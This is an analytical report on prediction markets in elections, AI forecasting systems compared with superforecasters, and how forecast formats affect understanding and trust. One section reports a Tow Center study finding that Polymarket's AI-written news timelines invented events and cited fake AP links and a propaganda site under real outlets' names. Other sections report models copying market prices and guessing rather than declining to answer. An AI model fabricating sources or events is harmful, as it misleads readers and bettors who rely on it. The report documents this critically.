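Insiders cause a different problem. If a campaign's pollster bets on private results, the price moves towards the truth, but other traders lose money. Kalshi bars political staff from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens who tried. On 31 August 2026 it announced a fine and a three-year suspension for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, who had traded on her own race, Levy reports. It had already banned another candidate for the same thing, nine months after a newsletter reported the case, according to the headline of the newsletter's article *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself*.

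A candidate who buys contracts on their own victory might be trying to profit, to look stronger, or both. Rasooly and Rozzi cite historical research showing that American politicians often bet on themselves in the hope of raising their apparent chances.

Suspicion can also go too far. After the midterms, the New York Times questioned a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races, but *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) finds other possible explanations in the trader's wider history. Among thousands of accounts, a few will have a long run of wins by luck.

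The problem is more serious when a bettor can change the event itself. Former congressman George Santos bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address, and he could guarantee a win by staying away. Contracts of this kind are becoming more common. ACDC found that 92% of congressional markets in the 2024 cycle were about who would win a race, compared with 55% in 2026. The rest cover things like turnout, endorsements and who will announce a candidacy, some of which one person can decide.

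Bettors can also try to manipulate whatever determines a contract's outcome. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on the price of bitcoin. Traders bought or sold real bitcoin in the last seconds to push its price past the level that decided the contract, and the researchers estimated that this cost ordinary participants $1.28 million. The bettors who threatened the Israeli reporter Emanuel Fabian were likewise trying to influence a news report whose wording could decide who got paid.

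### Odds as campaign material and as "proof" of fraud

Campaigns can quote favourable odds to donors just as they quote polls. In October 2024 Forbes reported a jump in Trump's odds as Elon Musk, who was backing him, promoted Polymarket. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* describes how a trader could profit by making a large purchase that raises the odds, then selling after the media report the jump as momentum and others buy. Documented cases of this are scarce.

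Some campaign professionals are unimpressed by betting odds. The Democratic strategist Steve Schale told Kennard (2026), in *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns*, that bettors are "not in any way representative of the voters that decide elections". This is a fair objection to using odds as a poll but a weaker one to using them as a forecast, since a good forecaster doesn't have to resemble the voters.

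The clearest misuse so far came after the Los Angeles primary, when influencers cited Pratt's odds as evidence of rigging. Those odds had fallen from 82% to 23% as officials counted late ballots, which usually favour Democrats. Some of the posts carried a "paid partnership" label from Kalshi or Polymarket, and Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that the companies had offered creators up to $500 a post. Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation, said that a paid promoter whose exchange gets a result wrong does better to allege fraud than to admit that the odds were wrong.

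Bettors also alleged fraud. The Miami Herald quotes a Kalshi user who had bet on Pratt and called the count the "same old California fraud". Kalshi asked its influencers to delete such posts, and before the midterms it told paid partners that it would drop anyone who alleged a rigged result without evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). These allegations did not depend on anyone manipulating the price, because people had treated 82% as a certainty.

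State and local officials have mostly tried to stop the people who run elections from betting on them. Jared DeMarinis, Maryland's elections chief, is barring poll workers from betting on elections and has asked the state to investigate whether the markets are legal there. The elections director of Delaware County, Pennsylvania, asked for a similar promise in the oath that poll workers take. About half the states have laws against betting on elections, and courts are still deciding whether those laws apply to federally regulated exchanges.

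Wisconsin makes it a felony to vote in an election after betting on it. When officials there reminded voters of this, Kalshi accused them of "active voter suppression", Democracy Docket reports. The law professor Rick Hasen disagreed, saying that nobody has a constitutional right to bet on elections. A Wisconsin resident who bets on an election and obeys the law cannot vote in it, which is a more direct effect on turnout than any forecast is likely to have.

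### From a moved price to a moved public

Researchers have shown that people can move prices on purpose, at least in small markets, and that reading a probability changes people's expectations. Nobody seems to have traced the effect of deliberate price manipulation on public opinion. The closest evidence is a laboratory study by Deck and colleagues, in which manipulated prices misled forecasters who had little other information.

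A rough estimate suggests the effect on ordinary voters would be small. In the survey experiment by Westwood and colleagues, a forecast 37 points above even odds raised people's own estimates to about 20 points above even. At that rate, a lasting 5-point push to the odds would move a reader's estimate by less than 3 points. In the voting game, a 5-point change in probability changed turnout by less than 1 point. Real voters know far more about the candidates than those participants did, and many never see the odds. Navigator Research (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in April, and 54% had heard nothing recently about prediction markets.

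Larger pushes to market odds would have more effect if they lasted, but a big unexplained jump is also more likely to attract traders who bet against it. Donors and journalists are more likely targets than voters, because they follow the odds closely and a single story about momentum can reach many of them. The effect on them could be substantial, but no one has measured it. A researcher could test the effect on donors by pushing prices at random in real congressional races and comparing the donations that followed, but that would interfere with the elections.

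## What changes when an AI system makes the forecast?

An AI forecaster can put a probability on almost any question within minutes. Good forecasts used to be much harder to get, as Alexander explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A forecast from a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. Prediction markets covered only a small selection of questions. A newsroom can now get a number for a House district that has no polls and no traders, and that number will look just like one from a market or an election model.

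### From a question to a number

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots, and publishes the method behind its own simple ones. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. For a question like this, a Metaculus bot first searches the internet for recent news. It then gives a language model the question, the exact rules for settling it, a summary of the news, the current date and about 30 lines of instructions. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen, and then end with a probability. The instructions also say that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

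The bot does this five times and submits a combination of the results, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the five answers are 55%, 60%, 62%, 66% and 70%, the median is 62%. Combining runs cancels much of the random variation, as averaging polls does, but it doesn't help if all five runs rely on the same misleading article.

Stronger systems do more at each step. Cassi, which led the ForecastBench benchmark in July 2026, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant material. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

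Some builders also adjust the final number. They may cap it, for example at 98%, or "extremize" it by pushing it further from 50%. Extremizing makes sense when forecasts rest on separate evidence, which together can justify more confidence than their average shows. Five runs of one model on the same news rely on the same evidence, so extremizing their average would make it overconfident.

Metaculus asked the makers of 48 forecasting bots about their design choices. Bots that extremized, meaning they pushed their probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, tended to score lower, and bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to score higher. These are only hints, because Metaculus tested 33 features on about 40 bots and none of the links was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

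### How the best systems compare with experts

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as expert humans on questions with clear rules and an answer due within months.

Metaculus has ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as the bots. It hides the professionals' answers so that bots can't copy them. When an event happens, the bots' score on a yes/no question is

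100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a bot team that gave 63% when the professionals gave 70% scores −10.5. The bot team's forecast combines those of the ten bots that did best on other questions. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into a probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots gave it about |
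|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. But the bot team included only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is like giving 62% where the professionals gave 70%. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Someone who gets odds from an unfamiliar AI service therefore can't assume that it forecasts as well as the top team.

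In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bots did better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer, such as the average price of petrol, and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as whether an inflation measure will be higher on a given date than it is now. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them into an index,

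(1 − √Brier score) × 100,

on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and, as Epoch AI explains, an uninformed guess gets 50.

In July 2026 the superforecasters still ranked first overall with a score of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company whose own system came fourth with 67.7. Several AI systems' scores on the benchmark were no longer distinguishable from the superforecasters' score. Cassi had passed the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 systems were ahead of them on an early leaderboard for dataset questions.

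Early leaderboards can overstate how well AI systems forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the early leaderboard in March, but only one was still ahead in April, after more questions were settled.

A more serious weakness is that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally work and update better in teams. The objection is fair, despite the company's commercial interest. The same July article cited Metaculus,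 where professionals had been beating bots "by a large margin". That was out of date by September, when Metaculus published its spring results as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

AI systems have also done well in open competition with people. De Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. Alexander estimates that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

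Researchers know less about AI forecasts on harder types of questions. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as "If the Democrats win, how will that change the chance of a stock-market crash?" Experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Even an accurate answer could mislead, because a bad economy might cause both the Democratic win and the crash. Headline writers would probably present it as a claim about what Democrats do to the stock market.

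### How much remains without the market price

For each market question, the systems on ForecastBench's main leaderboard receive a market price that is about ten days old when their forecasts are due. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models copied this price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model on these questions, gave exactly the market's number for 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a point. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

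*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses ForecastBench's public data to calculate the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much they depend on it.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
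| The same kind of models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

When the models were not given the market price, they did little better than if they had answered 50% every time. They did much better when they had it, but on average their changes made the forecasts less accurate than the price itself. About three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than the unchanged price would have.

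Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more recent than the price the systems had received. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than that day's price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price on a test without that correction, which is reasonable for them because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

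Unlike Cassi, the models that scored 51.5 couldn't search for news, so their score doesn't measure how well a strong system would do without market prices. Cassi could also look up a newer market price, so its 76.6 may partly reflect the market's information even if it ignored the price in the question.

Two other tests suggest that AI systems often add little information to market prices. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading models added almost no information to the prices of busy markets, even as the models became larger. Superforecasters added far more, but only one round included human forecasts. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that the system matched the market but did not beat it. According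 to the system's explanation of its April 2026 forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but that is almost no evidence that the humans were better, because a cut is only about 1.09 times as likely under a 100% forecast as under a 92% one.

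Copying a good market is a sensible way for an AI system to forecast accurately, but it causes harm when a newspaper prints the AI forecast beside the market odds as a second opinion. Before the Brazilian runoff, an AI system that repeated the market's roughly 80% price for Bolsonaro would have seemed to confirm it. Readers prone to correlation neglect, which means treating related sources as independent, would have become more confident in a number that was probably too high.

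### Errors that different models share

Asking several AI systems the same question helps less than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. As with polls, averaging doesn't remove shared errors, and there is good reason to expect the systems' errors to overlap substantially.

Many of the competing systems use the same underlying models. Among bot makers outside Metaculus who answered its spring survey, the ten best-placed all used a recent model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series for their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Models from different companies also share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even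 when different companies built them.

Metaculus's bots share a habit of favoring the status quo, probably because their instructions require them to give it weight. This usually helps, since two-thirds of the yes/no questions in the spring tournament ended in "no". Metaculus gives the example of whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, which he didn't. Professional forecasters put the chance at 78%, partly because he had gone the previous two years, while the bots put it at 20%.

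The same caution can cause errors when the world changes quickly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If a rival had said 50%, the result would be ten-to-one evidence for the rival's forecast. This is a single case, but Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Checking an AI forecast against an expert's would not have caught this error, because both made it.

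### Invented reasons for real price moves

AI systems can also invent the evidence that a reader would use to judge the odds. Some Polymarket pages have an experimental feature called Market Context, an AI-written timeline of news that describes how each event moved the price. For a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Tory Lysik and Dhrumil Mehta collected more than 65,000 timeline entries from all 152 such markets with at least $1 million at stake. CJR published the findings in *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026).

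The Tow Center sent the Associated Press 353 links from these pages that supposedly led to AP stories. The AP confirmed that none was authentic, because they lacked the identification code in its real article addresses. Almost a third of the markets with timeline entries contained such links, and the errors were concentrated in election markets.

Some of the events were invented too. According to one entry on the page for the 2028 presidential election, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running and the news had "polarized the electorate." She had made no such announcement. According to another entry six weeks later, a fundraising shortfall had caused a 40% collapse in her price. Both entries cited AP stories that don't exist, and the second link misspelled her name. In other entries, Pete Buttigieg withdrew from the 2028 race in March 2026, and Josh Shapiro lost his re-election bid in July 2025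 and won it two months later.

The entries described false events, but the price movements they explained came from real trades. A price can move because one person placed a large order or because of ordinary noise, so a system that has to give a reason for each move will probably sometimes give a false one. Readers would find the error hard to spot, because the chart does show a fall on that date.

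Other entries misreported real sources. An entry on 23 May cited the Financial Times as reporting a deal between the United States and Iran, but linked to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network. The newspaper had actually reported that the two countries were "edging closer", and quoted President Trump putting the odds at 50/50. Pravda Trump had turned this into a finished deal, and the timeline appears to have repeated the claim under the Financial Times's name. Polymarket's timelines cited the same network more than a thousand times, and dozens of the links were labelled as coming from outlets such as Reuters and the Wall Street Journal.

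These counts alone don't support CJR's description of the timelines as "saturated with hallucinations." If each of the 353 false links appeared once, they would affect about one entry in 185. But that estimate covers only invented AP links, and the study doesn't give an overall error rate. Even a low rate could mislead many readers, because the errors were on pages where people had bet millions of dollars.

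It isn't clear which company's software made the mistakes. The search results come from Linkup, a startup that sells web search for AI systems, but the Tow Center couldn't tell whether Polymarket shows Linkup's text directly or uses it to write its own. Neither company answered the Tow Center's questions.

Polymarket warns users in small text beside each timeline that the summary is experimental and AI-generated, isn't trading advice, and doesn't affect how the market is settled. In its rulebook, the company denies any duty to verify the information it displays, and users who open an account agree that they are "not relying on any of the information". These disclaimers are in tension with the chief executive's description of Polymarket as "the global truth machine."

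David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CJR that disclaimers like Polymarket's may make it harder for individual users to sue but wouldn't bind a newspaper whose name appears on false reports. A state attorney general could also bring a case for deceptive trade practices.

### A number for every question

Language models often guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed instead of declining to answer on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

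These rates count only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. If a model knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 12 wrong answers. A model that knows only 60 but guesses on 4% of the rest gives one or two. The second model might be better for someone who wants background facts for a forecast.

Abstaining is even harder for an AI system when it is asked for a forecast. The instructions to Metaculus's bots require them to end with a probability, and ForecastBench fills in 50% when a forecast is missing. An answer of 50% may therefore mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the system found nothing useful. The forecast can be reasonable in either case, but a journalist who reports that "AI sees a toss-up" needs to know which it is.

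### Where the public meets AI forecasts

Anyone can ask a chatbot who will win an election, and companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer more specialised forecasts, including conditional ones. Voting Monitor's composite figure for the Texas Senate race combines chatbots' answers with older tools. Google announced in November 2025 that Google Finance would use odds from Kalshi and Polymarket to answer users' questions about future events. There the AI system passes on someone else's forecast, and a reader may mistake it for the AI's own.

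The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The AI model learned from decades of weather records, and meteorologists can check its forecasts against the actual weather every day. Its good record is little evidence that a chatbot's election odds are reliable, even though people call both AI.

A chatbot's errors are also harder to trace than a market's. Everyone sees the same Kalshi price, and anyone can look it up after the election. A chatbot gives each user a separate answer, which may depend on how the question is worded and what the system found that day. Readers know about the chatbots that wrongly predicted a Republican Senate only because Wheeler published their answers. If millions of people had received the same prediction privately, there would be no public forecast to score or correct.

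### Do people defer to AI?

Whether people trust a computer more than a person seems to depend on what they have seen the computer do. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, including forecasts of which songs would become popular. People with professional forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less, which made them less accurate. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when it had outperformed the human alternative.

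Both studies predate ChatGPT, but together they suggest that new users may trust AI forecasts too much and abandon them too quickly after a memorable miss, such as an election-night upset.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) tested people who forecast with a language model's help. The 991 participants answered six questions. Some could consult a model instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and others had one that the researchers had made overconfident and inattentive to how often similar events happen. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than a comparison group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. It's encouraging that even the flawed assistant helped, although the gain may partly reflect how little help the comparison group had. Participants had been asked to think about a forecast and could question the model, so the result may not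 apply to people who glance at a number in the news.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) looked more closely at how people change their minds after AI advice. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person shown was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled each photograph "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

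On average, people moved about seven points towards the AI's recommendation. Those who had confidently disagreed with it moved most, those who had been unsure moved less, and those who had already strongly agreed hardly moved. This is nearly the reverse of what standard probability theory implies for advice of known reliability. If the AI is right 80% of the time and says "over 21", someone who thought that answer was 50% likely should move to 80%, while someone who thought it was 5% likely should move only to about 17%. The same pattern appeared whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was.

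The large moves may be reasonable, because a contradicted person might realise that they had misjudged the photograph. Judging ages also isn't forecasting, the advice came without a probability, and there was no human adviser for comparison. If the pattern carries over to elections, an AI prediction would most change the minds of people who were confident of the opposite result, and telling readers how accurate the system is wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

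People also carry their trust in an AI system from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and set its accuracy separately for each task. A person who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the system started the next with 3 to 4 points more, although the system's accuracy had changed. How much people relied on the system depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. This supports Lange's warning that users will extend an AI system's record to questions it doesn't cover, for example by trusting its prediction of a Senate race because it corrected their emails well.

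After feedback, people corrected these beliefs at about half the rate that probability theory implies. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that in 67.3% of cases people reported exactly the same belief after learning whether the AI had been right. When people did change their answer, the change was close to the implied size. Some who reported no change may have adjusted privately by amounts too small to report. These participants got feedback within moments, ten times per task, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an election may wait months to learn whether it was right.

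Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories mainly by supplying facts and arguments. They found little sign that people deferred to the AI because it seemed neutral. If the same holds for AI forecasts, the reasons printed beside the number would matter at least as much as the label "AI". Some of those reasons on Polymarket were made up.

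## How should a forecast be shown so that people understand it and trust it the right amount?

A newsroom can present the same 80% forecast as a percentage, "80 times in 100", a range, a hundred dots or the word "likely". Researchers have judged these formats by whether people understand the forecast, make better decisions with it, and trust it. A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

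### Which formats people understand

For elections, the best-supported advice is to show the expected vote share beside the chance of winning. Seeing both numbers helped people in the Pew panel experiment and in the French study.

A bare percentage leaves unclear what it is a percentage of. A frequency such as "80 times in 100" can fix this, but only if it is clear what the hundred things are, such as simulated elections. Changing the wording alone may not help much. In *Probability or Frequency?* (2009), the psychologists Joslyn and Nichols found that people understood percentages in weather forecasts at least as well as frequencies.

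A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as 100 dots, each an equally likely result, stacked by vote share. A candidate with a 73% chance of winning has 73 dots on the winning side. Earlier research reviewed in *Swaying the Public*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, suggests that such plots make people's estimates of a probability more consistent and improve everyday decisions. But when the researchers interviewed 13 people about the paper's own designs, 12 mistook elements such as dots for votes, districts or polls. The researchers therefore labelled the plots to say that one dot meant one election outcome. All 13 people preferred simple displays, which the researchers thought could create an illusion of certainty.

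Words like "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers because people differ considerably in what they take them to mean (earlier research cited in van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90% (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, 2014). People took the panel's words to mean chances closer to 50% than its scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

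### Which formats change decisions

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions*, asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company who had to decide whether to pay for salting the roads. Some saw only the forecast overnight temperature, while others also saw how uncertain it was. The people who saw the uncertainty were more likely to salt when it was worthwhile and to hold back when it wasn't.

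Stating a probability as a frequency can change people's decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When a report put the patient's chance of violence at 20%, 21% of the clinicians refused. When it said that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused. The frequency probably made them imagine the violent patients. A newspaper might use a frequency to remind readers that an 80% favourite can lose, though the effect may be weaker because an election upset is much less vivid than an assault.

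Showing a poll's margin of error can change how people intend to vote. In July and August 2021, shortly before Germany's federal election, researchers showed each of about 3,000 Germans one of eight versions of a poll. The versions differed in whether they showed margins of error, whether the conservative CDU/CSU led the Greens by three points or eight, and whether the text described the parties as almost tied or the CDU/CSU as clearly ahead.

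The margins had a consistent effect only when the gap was three points and the text called the race close. Right-leaning voters then became about 14 percentage points more likely to favour the CDU/CSU, and left-leaning voters about 11 points more likely to favour the Greens. The researchers think voters moved from smaller parties to the leading party on their side because the largest party would probably lead the next government. People who hadn't voted in the previous election showed no clear change. Participants stated their voting intentions minutes after reading a poll, and the effect on actual votes would probably be smaller.

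Overlapping margins of error can make a lead look weaker than it is. If a poll of 1,000 people has two parties at 35% and 32%, their margins of error overlap. Yet if random sampling were the only source of error, the leader would be about 88% likely to be ahead. Other survey errors lower that figure, so "almost tied" can be a fair description, but overlapping margins alone don't show that it is.

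### Four displays in the 2022 midterms

Yang and colleagues built a forecasting site for the 2022 races for governor to test different displays. In October they surveyed 1,327 people, nearly all from 15 states with uncertain races, about their emotions and their trust in election forecasts. Between 27 October and election day, 1,020 of them looked up their own state on the site, which showed each person one of four displays at random. After the election, 884 came back and saw the same display with the result marked on it.

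The table uses the forecast for Georgia on 27 October, which gave the Republican, Brian Kemp, a 73% chance of beating Stacey Abrams.

| Display | What people saw | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| One dotplot | 100 dots, with 73 on Kemp's side | Biggest rise in trust after the election, but large gaps between Democrats and Republicans |
| Two dotplots | A separate set of dots for each candidate | Smaller partisan gaps, but the most confusing |
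| Two shaded bars | Likely vote shares of 46.3–57% for Kemp and 43–53.7% for Abrams | Generally the strongest effects on trust and on intention to vote |
| Plinko | A one-minute animation of balls bouncing down a pegboard into piles | The most positive feelings, but some people found it unscientific |

The researchers measured trust on a seven-point scale, using ratings of qualities such as accuracy and fairness. Trust rose after people saw a forecast, by 0.50 points when the favourite was a Democrat and by 0.82 when the favourite was a Republican. Differences between the displays were smaller. When the favourite was a Republican, for example, trust was 0.29 points higher with the bars than with the Plinko display.

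The rise in trust of 0.50 to 0.82 points is hard to interpret because the October survey asked about election forecasts in general, while the later one asked about this particular forecast, and every participant had seen a display by then. Some of the increase may only mean that people trust a specific, professional-looking website more than forecasts in general. The comparisons between displays are more reliable because the researchers assigned the displays at random.

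The bars also raised people's stated intention to vote by 0.78 points more than the single dotplot did. All four displays came from the same forecast, so the difference came from the design alone. The researchers suggest that two overlapping distributions may make a race look closer. They chose not to recommend any display, partly because the effects depended on which party was ahead. Their participants were also unusually engaged. Of those who returned, 77% said they had voted, compared with about 46% of the public.

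Before the election, the most common reason people gave for trusting the forecast, in 25% of comments, was that it fitted what they already knew or believed. Only 2% mentioned that it took account of uncertainty. Afterwards, 38% said that it had matched the result, while only eight of the 905 comments referred to the probability of winning, even though the display had shown it.

### Ten elections in a row

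A forecaster needs to keep people's trust through several elections, including some upsets. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) studied this with ten simulated presidential elections. Each participant chose a Democrat, a Republican or an unnamed third option. Before each election, they saw a forecast and decided whether to vote. Afterwards, they saw the result, rated the forecast and chose a website for the next election's forecast. The websites differed only in how they displayed the forecast.

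Three experiments, with 498 people in total, tested forecast displays, and the most popular ones were carried forward. The text display showed, for instance, that Davis won 85 in 100 outcomes, along with a likely range of electoral votes.

| Participants | Displays on offer | Chance of choosing each for the last election |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Text, dotplot, range bars | 44%, 37%, 18% |
| 119 | Dotplot, Plinko | 66%, 34% |
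| 79 | Text, dotplot | 56%, 44% |

Text came first, with the dotplot a close second. The bars, which had done best in 2022, came last in the experiment that included them. The method may explain the difference, since people in 2022 rated the only display they saw, while people in 2024 could switch between displays. Stated trust hardly differed between the displays, at around 5 on a seven-point scale for both text and the dotplot.

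Yang and colleagues treat the choice of website as a sign of trust, but the choices are better evidence of which format people want to read than of which forecaster they believe. Every website offered forecasts of the same quality, so nobody could gain accuracy by switching. When people explained their choices, 22% mentioned accuracy, 19% how easy the display was to understand and 15% what they liked.

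The voting decisions are a better measure of how well people used the forecasts. Voting earned a participant one point more than abstaining if their candidate won and one point less if the candidate lost, so it was the better choice only when the candidate's chance was above 50%. In the largest experiment, when Davis had an 85% chance, an estimated 97% of Davis's supporters voted with the dotplot and 89% with the bars. When Davis had a 15% chance, 9% voted with the dotplot and 16% with the bars. The dotplot led more people to the better choice both times. It did worse than text when Davis had a 45% chance, with 65% voting compared with 50%, but voting at those odds earned only a tenth of a point less than abstaining on average.

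The researchers also tried showing a deliberately less certain forecast. They reasoned that people who read "71%" may treat the event as almost certain, so showing a wider spread of outcomes should leave them with roughly the right belief. For the text display, they multiplied the forecast's standard deviation by 2.14, which turns an 85% chance into Φ(1.036 / 2.14), or about 69%. They disclosed the adjustment in a note on the website.

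The adjustment raised ratings of the dotplot by 0.16 points and had no clear effect on which website people chose. It would also be risky in a newsroom. People in the Pew panel already underestimated a high chance they had just read, so the adjustment would make that error worse for readers like them. The published numbers would no longer be calibrated either, because favourites shown at 69% would win about 85% of the time.

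*In Dice We Trust* recommends showing a text summary first and offering a dotplot to people who want one. That seems sensible, because a site that offers only one format is more likely to suit one party's supporters. In the largest experiment, Democrats slightly preferred the dotplot, while other participants preferred text.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Editors may worry that readers will trust a number less if it comes with a range. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

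On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when no uncertainty was shown, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. The range barely affected trust in the people who produced the number.

The researchers repeated the test in a live BBC news story about unemployment, and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it just as much. As in the online experiments, the word "estimated" alone did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed.

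Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Their 10,519 participants, from 12 countries, read about the share of older COVID-19 patients needing hospital care. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly lowered trust in the source.

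These experiments concerned present facts, but a second study by Kerr and colleagues included a forecast. Some of its 2,309 British participants were told that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly lower trust in the number or its source. This is the closest evidence to election forecasting, and it suggests that a newsroom can publish a range without losing much trust.

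Readers may be right to trust a number less when its uncertainty is described vaguely. Someone who reads that it "could be somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether the error is 1% or 50%. A range would show how large the error could be.

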